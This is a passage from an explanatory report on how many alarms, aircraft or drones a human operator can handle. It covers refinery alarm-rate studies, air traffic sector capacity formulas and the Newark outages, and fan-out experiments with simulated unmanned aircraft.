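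Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America, and found that few plants came close to meeting the limit for upsets. About a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and the median was 1.77. But 24 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms, and only two never had more than 20 in ten minutes. Those two may not have had a serious upset during the study. The companies also acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

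### Experiments that varied the rate

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, paid Louisiana State University to test the limits directly. In the first experiment, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 participants ran a simulated liquid pipeline. Each completed ten scenarios, at five alarm rates on each of two displays. One display listed alarms in order of arrival, and the other grouped them by priority.

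Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by two researchers involved in the programme, describes the participants as engineering and construction management students. Their response times did not differ between one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but were significantly longer at 20. Uhack also found significant differences in accuracy across alarm rates and displays. Grouping alarms by priority improved performance at the highest rate by about 40%, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. The students maintained their performance on high-priority alarms by taking longer over the others, much as the pilots in the simulator studies put flying first.

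Those scenarios lasted only ten minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than the guidelines recommend. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) therefore tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, with 5% of the alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. The operators responded significantly more slowly at 30 alarms than at 25 and began to build up a backlog.

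In their *Chemical Processing* article, Strobhar and Harvey report that these professionals took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds, so the utilisation formula predicts a backlog, with the operator needing 130% of the available time. Some of the extra seconds may have been waiting rather than work, which would make 130% too high. Either way, a model with a fixed handling time would miss the slowdown, which happened because operators had to spend more time assessing new alarms as the rate rose.

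In the two experiments, students reached their breaking point somewhere between 10 and 20 alarms in ten minutes, and professionals between 25 and 30. Skill explains part of the gap. When the professionals repeated some of the students' scenarios, the two groups were about equally fast at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A trainee observed only at low alarm rates could therefore seem as good as a veteran. The mix of alarms may also explain part of the gap, because the professionals saw fewer high-priority alarms at the rate of 30 than the students had seen at ten.

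Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the industry limits are conservative, which seems right for operators who only handle alarms. The operators in these experiments had no other duties, whereas the estimate of 49 seconds per alarm came from people handling full plant upsets in a simulator. The 80% rule allows 24 alarms in ten minutes if each takes 20 seconds, but fewer than ten if each takes 49. The experiments do not show which figure fits a real emergency, although when nobody has diagnosed the fault, an alarm is likely to take closer to 49 seconds, or longer.

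### How a count misleads

Many alarms require almost no thought. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the activity. One alarm sounded 921 times in a week, an average of 0.9 times per ten minutes, which is nearly the whole allowance for normal running. Operators probably learned almost nothing from it after the first few dozen times. In a dissertation at the University of Southern Queensland, Hills found that such frequent alarms corrupt performance measurements.

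The measured alarm rate also depends on what a plant counts. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, collected 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships over about 48,000 hours. If every event were a new alarm, that would average around 140 alarms every ten minutes. But systems often log an event when an alarm sounds, when someone acknowledges it and when it clears, so the true rate may be far lower. The study still found too many alarms during upsets and a large number with little operational value.

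The count of 275 alarms probably overstates the number of separate problems at Milford Haven, because many of the alarms would have been consequences of others. No operator would have spent 49 seconds on each one.

An alarm count can also understate workload. It gives the same weight to a valve that needs one click and a column that is filling for no known reason. It also leaves out faults that raise no alarm, such as an outlet that is closed while the screen shows it open, and the work of finding them. During most of the five hours at Milford Haven, the hard task was understanding the plant, and the escalation principle from the shuttle case suggests that this demand can grow without any new alarms.

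Acknowledgement time, one of the measures in the pipeline experiments, is also a doubtful sign of attention outside the laboratory. In many control systems, one command acknowledges a whole page of alarms, so a log may show prompt responses to alarms that nobody read. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite a 1984 study by Zwaga and Veldkamp in which operators tended to acknowledge alarms that kept switching on and off before finding their source. A dangerous condition could then develop while the alarm light stayed steady.

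Some researchers want to measure what an alarm leads to. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* notes that most standards focus on alarm load and few consider how operators responded. It proposes measuring how informative an alarm is and whether operators can act on it, and compares these measures before and after a refinery unit reviewed its alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) uses statistical models to find operator behaviours that predict a correct response to an alarm. If those predictions are accurate in working control rooms, supervisors could send help to an operator who is likely to make a mistake, even when the alarm rate looks normal.

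### Removing, ranking and suppressing alarms

The usual first step is a review that the industry calls rationalisation. For each alarm, staff ask what the operator should do when it sounds, what will happen if nobody responds, and how long the operator has to act. If the operator has nothing to do, they remove the alarm or turn it into a log entry. They also repair the "worst actors", the few alarms that sound most often.

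This works well in normal operation. One of the sites that Reising and Montgomery describe cut its average alarm rate by nearly 40% just by fixing its most frequent alarms, which were mostly duplicates and notices of harmless changes in status. Another site began with a full review, then went through its most frequent alarms every month. In its third year, its alarm rate was about 6% of the original. The review had increased the number of configured alarms by nearly 20%, so the number of configured alarms is a poor guide to how often alarms go off.

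A third site cut its average alarm rate by about 75% in six months but still had high rates after major upsets. Alarms that sound all day are mostly faulty or badly set, but each alarm in a flood may be correct, so removing the daily nuisances helps most when operators have time to spare. The tool that saved six minutes in every quiet hour had the same limitation. Operators also use alarms to keep track of the plant, so removing too many can make that harder. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that organisations aiming for EEMUA's limits may need a tenfold reduction and that they struggle to achieve it while preserving situation awareness.

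Ranking alarms by priority helps in a flood because operators will neglect some alarms, and the ranks show which ones can wait. The pipeline experiments suggest that people use the ranks this way. Ranking fails if nearly every alarm is marked urgent, as at Texaco, or if the one alarm that explains the others has a low priority and sits at the bottom of a long list. The display also has to suit the operator's task at that moment. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, found that alarm summary displays did not fully meet operators' needs in an upset.

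Suppression goes further by holding back alarms that give the operator no new information. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from an association of oil and gas producers, covers several methods. A time delay stops a reading that hovers around its limit from repeatedly setting off the same alarm. State-based suppression adjusts alarms to the plant's operating state, so a pump that staff have switched off does not set off a low-flow alarm. Event-based suppression holds back the alarms that follow from a known fault. Suppose a pump trips and sets off eleven further alarms for low flow, low pressure and changing levels. The system could show only the trip, which would save the operator about nine minutes at 49 seconds per alarm.

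Hills estimated that targeted suppression might cut alarms by about 30%. But if one of the eleven alarms has a different cause, such as a leak, suppression could hide it from the operator. Suppression rules can also fail when the signals they use are wrong. At Milford Haven, a rule based on the valve's reported position would have treated the outlet as open, and could have hidden the alarms that showed otherwise. A display that compared flow in with flow out would have been safer, and HSE recommended overviews of that kind.

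### Grouping and explaining alarms with machine learning

Engineers have to write suppression rules in advance, one fault at a time. Machine learning could instead use past records to find which alarms belong together. *LMT* (2026) describes a statistical method that uses the text and timing of alarms to graph which parts of a process tend to set off alarms in others. In a simulated chemical process, trouble with the feed led to alarms in the reactor, the catalyst and the distillation column. An operator facing fifty alarms could then start with the feed. But one alarm often precedes another merely because its limit is tighter or its sensor is faster. A graph learned from timing may therefore still point to the wrong cause, and operators would need a way to check it.

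Detectors that learn what normal operation looks like can also add alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 of them on disturbances designed to resemble attacks, with false alarms limited to 0.1%. On a simulated plant, the classical statistical methods detected six of seven disturbances perfectly. Detection rates from the simulation did not hold on data from a real sodium test facility, where neural networks did worst. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that makes one decision a second would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour, more than half of the six alarms an hour from all sources that EEMUA considers very likely acceptable.

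Studies measure the performance of such tools more often than their effect on operators. *Quantifying the effectiveness of an alarm management system through human factors studies* tested Early Warning, a tool that predicts when critical alarms will occur. People with the tool reached a diagnosis sooner but did not identify the root cause correctly more often. Faster diagnosis without better accuracy would have helped little at Milford Haven, where the operators had hours but worked on the wrong problem.

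Language models can put a plant's state into words, and *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) claims that this reduces cognitive load. Its evidence is that the model, GPT-4o, quoted sensor values correctly and gave specific step-by-step advice. Both are necessary, but neither measures an operator's workload. The expert systems that operators ignored in the 1980s also produced explanations, often when nobody had time to read them.

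The best evidence that shorter messages help comes from outside the process industries. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. A briefing beforehand covered either most or only a few of the problems. For some participants, a voice assistant announced each problem in full, in order, until it ran out of time. For others, it left out what the briefing had covered, so someone expecting trouble with drone 3's battery would hear only "battery low". Full messages took 1.5 to 3 times as long as the shortened ones.

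Participants understood the short messages almost as reliably as the full ones. With the short messages, they detected more problems overall, and sooner, without reporting more mental demand. The benefit was largest for people who knew least beforehand, because the assistant used the time saved to report problems they had not heard about. But each scene lasted only about 17 seconds, and the assistant had the exact contents of the briefing. In a control room it would have to estimate what an operator remembers six hours into a shift, and a wrong estimate could lead it to omit a detail the operator needed.

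Another approach is to let language models handle the fault, so that fewer alarms need a person. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, gave small language models control over pumps and settings in a simulated chemical plant, with automatic safety shutdowns the models could not bypass. With no intervention, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With a check on each proposed action, agents using three of the four models reduced this to between five and eight. The weakest model's results depended on the type of check. It had 13 stops with no check, seven when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when a language model judged them.

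The comparison is with a plant that nobody was operating, so it does not show whether the agents did better than people would have, but it does suggest how alarm counts could become less informative. In four scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, no single action available to the agents could save the plant. If agents handle the ordinary faults and pass on cases like these, the operator will see fewer alarms, but each will take longer to understand, and a limit of ten alarms in ten minutes may be much too high.

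## Air traffic control: limiting traffic before controllers are overloaded

Refinery operators have to deal with whatever alarms a fault produces, but air traffic managers routinely keep aircraft on the ground when they estimate that controllers' workload would otherwise be too high. This is a form of load shedding, which means deliberately reducing or refusing incoming work so that operators are not overwhelmed.

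Controllers work in sectors, blocks of airspace that each have a radio frequency and one controller or a small team. They approve climbs, descents and turns, pass aircraft on to the next sector, and keep them apart, typically by 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Most sectors have room for more aircraft than anyone could manage. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, note that the usual limit on traffic is the number of aircraft that controllers can handle safely.

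### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

The simplest measure of a sector's load is a count, either of the aircraft that enter it in an hour or of those in it at the same moment. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives each sector a limit on the second number, called the Monitor Alert Parameter. When forecast traffic exceeds the limit, traffic managers get a warning. From 1995 to 2018, the FAA calculated the limit from the average time that aircraft spent in the sector:

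limit = average minutes in the sector × 60 ÷ 36

The FAA calculated the limit for a sector by dividing the time aircraft take to cross it, in seconds, by 36. It rounded the result and capped it at 18, although local staff could adjust it. If aircraft take six minutes to cross a sector, the limit is 6 × 60 ÷ 36 = 10 aircraft. At 12 minutes the formula gives 20, so the cap of 18 applies.

The formula assumes that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's time. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* derives this figure from a rule that sectors work best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, since 15 minutes divided by 25 is 36 seconds. The FAA's Vern Payne gave another origin at a 2025 workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, saying that observers had sat behind controllers with stopwatches, according to ICAO's record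 of the questions and answers, *Airspace Capacity* (2025). The rule of 25 may have come from those timings.

This is the utilisation calculation in another form. If ten aircraft are in a sector and each stays six minutes, a new one enters every 36 seconds, so a controller who spends 36 seconds on each is busy 100% of the time. If 18 aircraft are in a sector that takes 15 minutes to cross, one enters every 50 seconds, and the same 36 seconds per aircraft keeps the controller busy 72% of the time. Controllers can therefore have very different amounts of spare time when they get the same warning. The warning concerns a short peak, which makes a limit of 100% less risky, but the controller still has no time for work not counted in the 36 seconds.

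In *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) found the formula accurate for most sectors but said it tended to overestimate the capacity of small and large ones. They described the formula as based entirely on the work of handing aircraft over between sectors.

Hanson and colleagues recalculated the limits for Miami's control centre, using 779,095 flights from five months of 2015. In one sector, the average crossing took 15.5 minutes, for which the formula gives the maximum of 18 aircraft, but the centre had set the limit at 10. In another, the average was 6.3 minutes and the formula gave about 11, but the centre allowed 15. Crossing times varied widely in the first sector and very little in the second, which the researchers took as a sign that traffic in the first was more complex. A sector's calculated limit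 also varied across seven similar weeks, by 1.9 aircraft on average and by as many as 4.6.

The Miami staff had apparently noticed the formula's faults and corrected for them from experience. In several sectors, then, staff started from a calculated traffic limit and adjusted it using their own judgement.

### Adding up the tasks

In 2018 the FAA replaced the formula with a model it had developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) explains that the old method ignored the complexity of traffic in each sector and did not cover sectors that controllers had temporarily combined. The new model estimates the time needed for each kind of task, such as accepting an aircraft, changing its altitude, scanning the screen, coordinating with other sectors and resolving conflicts. It adds up these times over each 15-minute period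 and sets the limit at 90% of the period, or 810 of the 900 seconds.

Traffic managers still need a number of aircraft, so analysts convert the workload back into a count. They sort a sector's past traffic by complexity and set a value for each type, based on the highest count observed. In the FAA's example, level traffic with few conflicts has a value of 22, and delayed traffic with many conflicts has a value of 17. Averaging the values, weighted by how often each type occurs, gives a limit of 20. That limit suits a typical day but is too high when most traffic is delayed with many conflicts. FAA rules allow staff to lower it. Hanson and colleagues heard that, under the old formula, traffic managers often worked to a lower number in bad weather without entering it in the system.

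EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, estimates the capacity of airspace sectors by simulation. Russo, in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, describes how the software simulates a day's traffic and generates the controller's tasks. When an aircraft enters a sector, for example, the controller takes the pilot's first call, updates the flight data and searches for conflicts. The software adds up the task times for each hour, and a sector reaches its capacity when the total is 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. The remaining 30% allows for recovery and for work that the simulation cannot represent as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL calls 32 to 41 minutes a heavy load and 18 to 31 minutes a medium one.

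If each flight brought 70 seconds of tasks, a sector would reach 42 minutes of work at 36 flights an hour. But the time per flight is likely to rise with traffic, because the number of pairs of aircraft that might conflict grows faster than the number of aircraft. EUROCONTROL therefore fits a curve to the simulated workload at different traffic levels and uses it to find the number of flights at which workload reaches 70%. At least two working controllers from each unit check the routes, tasks and conflict rules.

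Brazil and Saudi Arabia use a simpler formula, based on radio calls. The number of aircraft one controller can handle is the time each aircraft spends in the sector, multiplied by the share of the controller's time that is available and divided by the total length of the calls each aircraft needs. In Brazil's example, aircraft stay 12 minutes, each needs six calls of nine seconds, and 60% of the controller's time is available. The result is 0.6 × 720 ÷ 54 = 8 aircraft. The old American formula would have allowed 18 for the same 12-minute stay. The calls in the example may not be typical, but the American figure is more than twice the Brazilian one, which suggests that estimated capacity depends heavily on the method.

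### Is 70% a real threshold?

ICAO's *Workshop Key Takeaways* gives workload limits of 90% for the FAA, 70% for EUROCONTROL, and 60% for Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Differences in controllers' abilities seem unlikely to explain so wide a range. At the ICAO workshop, Payne attributed the FAA's higher limit to automation that handles routine coordination and leaves controllers more time to keep aircraft apart. The organisations also count different things as work. The FAA's model includes scanning the screen, whereas EUROCONTROL counts general monitoring as part of the remaining 30%. If monitoring took 20% of a controller's time, the same hour could be measured as 70% by EUROCONTROL's method and 90% by the FAA's.

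Russo reports that EUROCONTROL settled on 70% during its first studies of this kind, while adjusting the software's task logic and running real-time simulations with controllers. EUROCONTROL therefore tuned the threshold and the task model to fit each other. The figure may work well in that simulator, but someone who uses it with a different list of tasks has no reason to expect the same result.

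In separate research on unmanned vehicles, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published a 2007 experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, and the researchers proposed 70% busy time as a general threshold for a decline in performance, the same figure as in air traffic control. But the experiment tested only three levels of load, so it cannot show that the decline begins at 70% rather than 65% or 75%. Busy time also resembles fan-out, the estimated maximum number of robots or vehicles one person can supervise, since both depend on how long the operator spends on each vehicle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) discusses the two measures together.

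Queueing theory gives no reason to choose 70% either, because the average wait rises more and more steeply as busy time increases, with no abrupt change at any point. The calculation for refinery alarms used 80%. On this evidence, 70% is a convention. There are good reasons to leave controllers a margin, but its size should depend on which tasks the planner has already counted.

### Counting conflicts as well as aircraft

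Twelve aircraft flying in a line at the same speed need much less attention than twelve that are climbing and descending across each other's paths. Researchers have tried to measure this difference with "dynamic density", a score that combines the aircraft count with features such as the distances between aircraft, the angles at which their paths converge, and changes in altitude, speed and heading. They use regression to set each feature's weight so that the score matches controllers' own ratings of traffic difficulty as closely as possible.

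Kopardekar and Magyarits, in *Dynamic Density*, report a large test at four US control centres. Controllers and supervisors watched replays of real traffic and rated its complexity every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model combined features that several organisations had proposed. On twelve traffic samples held out for testing, its predictions were within one point of the rating in about 63% of cases, or 77% excluding cases with missing data.

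In *Airspace Complexity Measurement* (2009), Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues then ran a simulation in which controllers from Cleveland handled the traffic themselves and gave ratings every five minutes. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each model explained. The percentages for the first study are the squares of its published correlations, 0.624 and 0.479.

| Study | Participants | Ratings | Complexity model | Aircraft count alone |
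|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopardekar and Magyarits, replays from 36 sectors | 72 | Over 6,400 | 39% | 23% |
| Kopardekar and colleagues, simulation of 3 sectors | 7 | 693 | 69% | 46% |

Complexity models clearly predict controllers' ratings better than an aircraft count does. Whether the models improved between the studies is less clear, because the aircraft count also explained twice as much in the second one. Both could have done better because the second study had more accurate data on aircraft positions, and because controllers may rate traffic more consistently when they are handling it. The second study's 693 ratings also came from a handful of people in nine sessions, so they contain less information than 693 independent ratings would.

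The weights are hard to interpret. The final equation uses 17 of the 52 features the researchers started with, and in it each additional climbing aircraft lowers the predicted complexity if the other features stay the same. Climbing aircraft normally add work, so this weight probably reflects overlap between features. A traffic manager who saw the score rise could not safely use the weights to decide which aircraft to move.

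A model for flow control also has to work from forecasts. When Kopardekar and Magyarits used forecasts made up to two hours ahead, the complexity model's correlation with ratings was 0.633, compared with 0.411 for the forecast aircraft count. *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management*, by Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke at MITRE, assessed complexity measures partly by how well they could be forecast over the same period. A measure that depends on two aircraft passing six miles apart may describe current traffic accurately but be of little use for predicting traffic two hours ahead, when one of the aircraft has not yet taken off.

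Machine learning has not clearly solved these problems. Neural networks have predicted complexity ratings about as well as linear models, and the researchers who compared them attributed the remaining error to the raters, who disagree with each other and with their own earlier scores. If that is right, a more powerful model trained on the same kind of ratings will not help much. The ratings are also only a substitute for what matters most, so a model can predict them accurately without predicting whether a controller will miss a conflict.

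### From a forecast to fewer flights

The FAA's current order, *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, requires traffic managers to look at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. When a red alert appears, they analyse the traffic, tell the controllers' area what to expect and recommend a response. They also log the alert, their analysis and any action. The limit triggers this review, but traffic may exceed it.

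Hanson and colleagues list the usual responses. Managers can accept a short peak, assign another controller to the sector or split it in two. If that is not enough, they can reroute flights, hold them in the air, delay departures or require more distance between aircraft on the same route. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers eight nautical miles a minute, so increasing the spacing from 10 to 20 miles cuts the flow from 48 to 24 aircraft an hour.

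Splitting a sector avoids delays but needs another controller. On 23 January 2025, the FAA divided a busy sector in the Jacksonville centre's airspace at about 37,000 feet. The old sector had a peak capacity of 21 aircraft in 15 minutes, and the new ones have 20 and 21. Each time the second sector opens, the controller on duty has to brief the second controller, move aircraft to the new frequency and transfer them. This adds work, so it helps to split the sector before the peak arrives. Bringing extra responders into a software outage adds the same kind of work.

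Delaying departures needs no extra controllers, but it does not reduce the number of aircraft already in the air. Flow control therefore works best for demand managers can foresee, such as a holiday peak or a line of storms. Its benefits are also hard to measure. Hanson and colleagues could not trace delays to individual alerts, because the FAA did not keep the forecasts managers had seen and did not record delays by sector. In addition, if managers limit a sector to 12 aircraft, they cannot observe whether 15 would have overloaded its controllers.

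However, setting traffic limits lower than necessary delays flights. ICAO's *The need for ATFM* gives European targets of 0.9 minutes of delay per flight in 2025 and 0.7 in 2026. Authorities that must meet such targets have a reason to set limits as high as is safe, but this is hard to do when the limits are based partly on convention.

### When the controllers' equipment failed at Newark

Capacity models assume that controllers can see aircraft and talk to pilots. On 28 April 2025, the controllers handling traffic around Newark Liberty International Airport, near New York, lost both radar and radio for about 90 seconds. AIN's *DOT Watchdog To Probe Shift of Newark ATC Management* (2025) attributes the failure to a burnt copper wire.

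The FAA had moved control of this airspace from New York to a facility in Philadelphia in July 2024, because the New York facility was short of staff and few of its trainees qualified. The radar processing system stayed in New York and sent data to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines. Another outage of about 90 seconds affected radar and communications at 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, and on 19 May the controllers lost their radio frequencies for about two seconds. The FAA said all aircraft remained safely separated during the 19 May failure.

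In its dated statements on Newark, the FAA (2025) reported on 5 May that some controllers had taken time off to recover from the stress of the outages, and that it could not replace them quickly because the work is so specialised. The area had few people to spare. According to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025), it had 24 fully certified controllers against a target of 38, and 16 of the 24 were due to return to New York by the end of July 2026. (The FAA's statements from the same month give 22.)

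A workload model based on busy time would have predicted little disruption from the April outage. At 36 seconds per aircraft, even a controller with no spare time falls only two or three aircraft behind in 90 seconds. But during the outage, controllers could not see the aircraft or give instructions, however much spare time they had. They had to rely on the separation they had already set up and on pilots and other facilities. The leave that controllers took afterwards reduced capacity for much longer than the outage lasted. None of the methods described above accounts for controllers going on leave after a frightening event.

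Load shedding could not help with aircraft already in the area on 28 April, but it helped the FAA adapt afterwards. The FAA slowed arrivals and departures the same day, even after the equipment was working again, because it was then short of staff. On 20 May it limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour until daily runway construction ended in mid-June, and to 34 of each after that. These limits were 27% and 12% below the previous limit of 77 flights an hour in total.

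The FAA set these limits by comparing delays and cancellations with airlines' schedules, according to its order, and did not derive them from a model of controller workload. Since 15 April, when the daily runway closure began, airlines had cancelled an average of 34 arrivals a day, and the average delay among late arrivals had reached 137 minutes by 5 p.m. The closure, the staff shortage and the equipment failures all contributed, and the order does not separate their effects. The limit of 34 reflects staffing and equipment more directly than the limit of 28, because it applied when the runway was open. The FAA reported smooth operations over the Memorial Day holiday in late May, but a quiet weekend with fewer flights is weak evidence of how much each measure helped.

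The FAA also worked on the causes. On 3 July 2025 it moved the link between New York and Philadelphia to new fibre-optic lines on two separate paths, so that a break in one would not cut off the controllers. It planned to process the radar data in Philadelphia as well and had 22 controllers and supervisors in training by June. In September 2025 it raised the limit to 72 flights an hour and extended it to 24 October 2026. The transport department's inspector general opened an audit of the relocation in July 2025. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the audit office had raised questions about backup systems, staffing, training and resilience.

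Communications failed again on 21 September 2026. *All ground stops lifted at EWR, JFK, TEB, LGA and PHL* (Prussin and Soisson, 2026) reports that a railway crew had accidentally cut a fibre line, and that the FAA temporarily stopped flights to Newark and four other airports. *Flights halted at Philadelphia, Newark and Teterboro airports due to equipment outage* (The News International, 2026) reports that the FAA linked the disruption to some radio frequencies at the Philadelphia facility. The facility's communications were still vulnerable to a single accident more than a year after the 2025 upgrade, though this does not prove that the upgrade failed, because the affected frequencies may have depended on lines outside it. Stopping departures kept more aircraft from heading towards controllers with reduced equipment, but it spread the disruption to airports across the region.

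### Letting software take the easy flights

Another way to raise capacity is to let software handle part of the traffic. In one exploratory study, 15 professional controllers assessed how complex individual flights were and marked which other aircraft contributed to that complexity. The researchers used these assessments to train a machine-learning model that could help separate basic flights, which software might handle, from those that need a person. Most complexity models give one score to a whole sector, so they cannot be used to separate individual flights.

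Automation may reduce a controller's work by less than it reduces the number of flights. Suppose a sector has 20 flights, of which 12 are simple and need 20 seconds each and 8 are complicated and need 60 seconds each. The average is 36 seconds, as in the old American formula. If software takes the 12 simple flights, the controller has 60% fewer aircraft but only a third less work. If a manager then doubled the number of complicated flights to 16, the controller would still have fewer aircraft than the original 20, but 960 seconds of work instead of 720.

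The division also fails if a simple flight becomes complicated, for instance because its pilot asks to avoid a storm. The controller then has to notice the change and take over an aircraft that a program has been following. That takes longer than continuing with an aircraft the controller already knows, and a storm that affects several flights is likely to cause several transfers at about the same time.

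If the software fails, the controller has to take back all 12 flights at once. Kopardekar and colleagues gave this kind of failure as a reason to measure complexity, so that designers do not leave a person with more traffic than they can manage. The FAA's 90% limit already relies on automated coordination, and Payne told the ICAO workshop that managers should reduce capacity when automation has problems. With software handling most flights, managers would have to reduce it before a failure, because they cannot delay departures of aircraft already in the sector. The safe limit would then depend on how many flights the controller could take back, and it might be little higher than the limit without the software.

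## Four unmanned aircraft and one operator: predicting how many machines a person can supervise

Airline pilots can notice a fault and start dealing with it while they wait for a controller to answer. A drone has no pilot on board, and its remote operator may be watching several other drones. Armed forces and delivery companies want to know how many drones one person can supervise, because that largely determines how many operators they must train and pay. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, cites early simulations in which one person controlled from one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did by themselves.

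### From neglect time to fan-out

In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other robotics researchers proposed a formula for fan-out, the maximum number of machines one person can supervise. It uses neglect time, which is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator takes to bring its performance back up.

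Suppose each machine can run alone for 600 seconds and then needs 80 seconds of help. After helping one machine, the operator has 600 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to help 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 others. Counting the original machine as well gives

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 8.5

This is the utilisation formula rearranged. Each machine takes up 80 of every 680 seconds, or about 12% of the operator's time, so 8.5 machines take up all of it. At the 70% limit from air traffic control, the same operator could supervise about six.

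The formula assumes that each machine needs help at exactly the moment the operator becomes free, and that the operator notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time that machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each machine in the example waits 300 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from 8.5 to 600 ÷ 380 + 1, or about 2.6.

A machine waits because the operator is busy with another machine, has not noticed the problem, or is still working out a solution and sending it. Cummings and Mitchell count that last delay as part of interaction time.

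The revised formula treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time, which it does not. While a drone circles unnoticed, the delay harms the mission, but the operator may be doing nothing. In the example, waiting reduces the share of time that each machine works acceptably from 88% to 61%, but the operator still spends only 80 seconds on each machine per cycle. The figure of 2.6 is therefore more like a score with a penalty for delay than a number of machines. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as a more conservative upper limit and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

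### Twelve people, four aircraft

To measure these delays, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. Operators watched their progress, changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire weapons. They also answered occasional questions from a simulated commander. Nine participants were officers or officer cadets, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. Each received 90 minutes to two hours of training.

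The researchers divided them into four groups of three, each with a different version of the software.

| Version | Help the software gave |
|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline for each aircraft |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of future busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule |
| Superactive | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

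Each person did two 30-minute sessions in random order, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so that a strike lasting hours fit into half an hour.

Once operators had selected an aircraft in trouble, they took 81.5 seconds on average to send it a solution. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another. But when the operator had not noticed the problem, the average wait was 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

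Some operators forgot to order an attack and left the aircraft circling over its target. Others let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was not doing any other task, so this time would count as spare capacity in a measure of busy time. A queueing model would also leave out these delays, because it assumes a free operator starts on the next request immediately.

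The researchers relied on mouse clicks and time stamps, however, which cannot show what someone is thinking. An operator who had seen a problem but was still considering what to do before clicking on the aircraft would probably have looked the same as one who had missed it. Some of the 264 seconds may therefore have been thinking time. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that they could not isolate the time people needed to reorient themselves when switching between aircraft.

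Using the measured delays from the harder session in the revised formula reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction was for the superactive version, which armed and fired automatically. This left operators with less to do, but they still overlooked problems that required replanning.

### Why the workload warnings backfired

The active version should have helped operators spread out their work. Its algorithm searched the next 15 minutes for times when several aircraft would need attention at once, highlighted them and suggested postponing an attack. The operator could then ask the simulated command for a later deadline. Command took five seconds to answer each request and was more likely to approve those made well in advance.

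In the harder session, aircraft waited significantly longer in the queue with this version than with the superactive one, and about as long as with the plain text table. When operators had a free moment, they fixated on removing future busy periods and overlooked aircraft that already needed help. The suggestions encouraged this because solving one conflict sometimes created another, so operators often had more to fix. Most of the waiting built up late in the session, when several difficult replanning tasks arrived together.

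Here an aid meant to reduce workload became another task. It took up quiet moments when operators could have checked on the other aircraft, a kind of distraction the National Research Council panel had warned about. This differs from what Wiener called clumsy automation, which adds work when people are busiest.

Each version had three participants, though, so one unusually distractible person could have produced much of this effect. The difference between the active and superactive versions in time lost to unnoticed problems was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Four versions make six pairs, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference in queueing time is somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.009).

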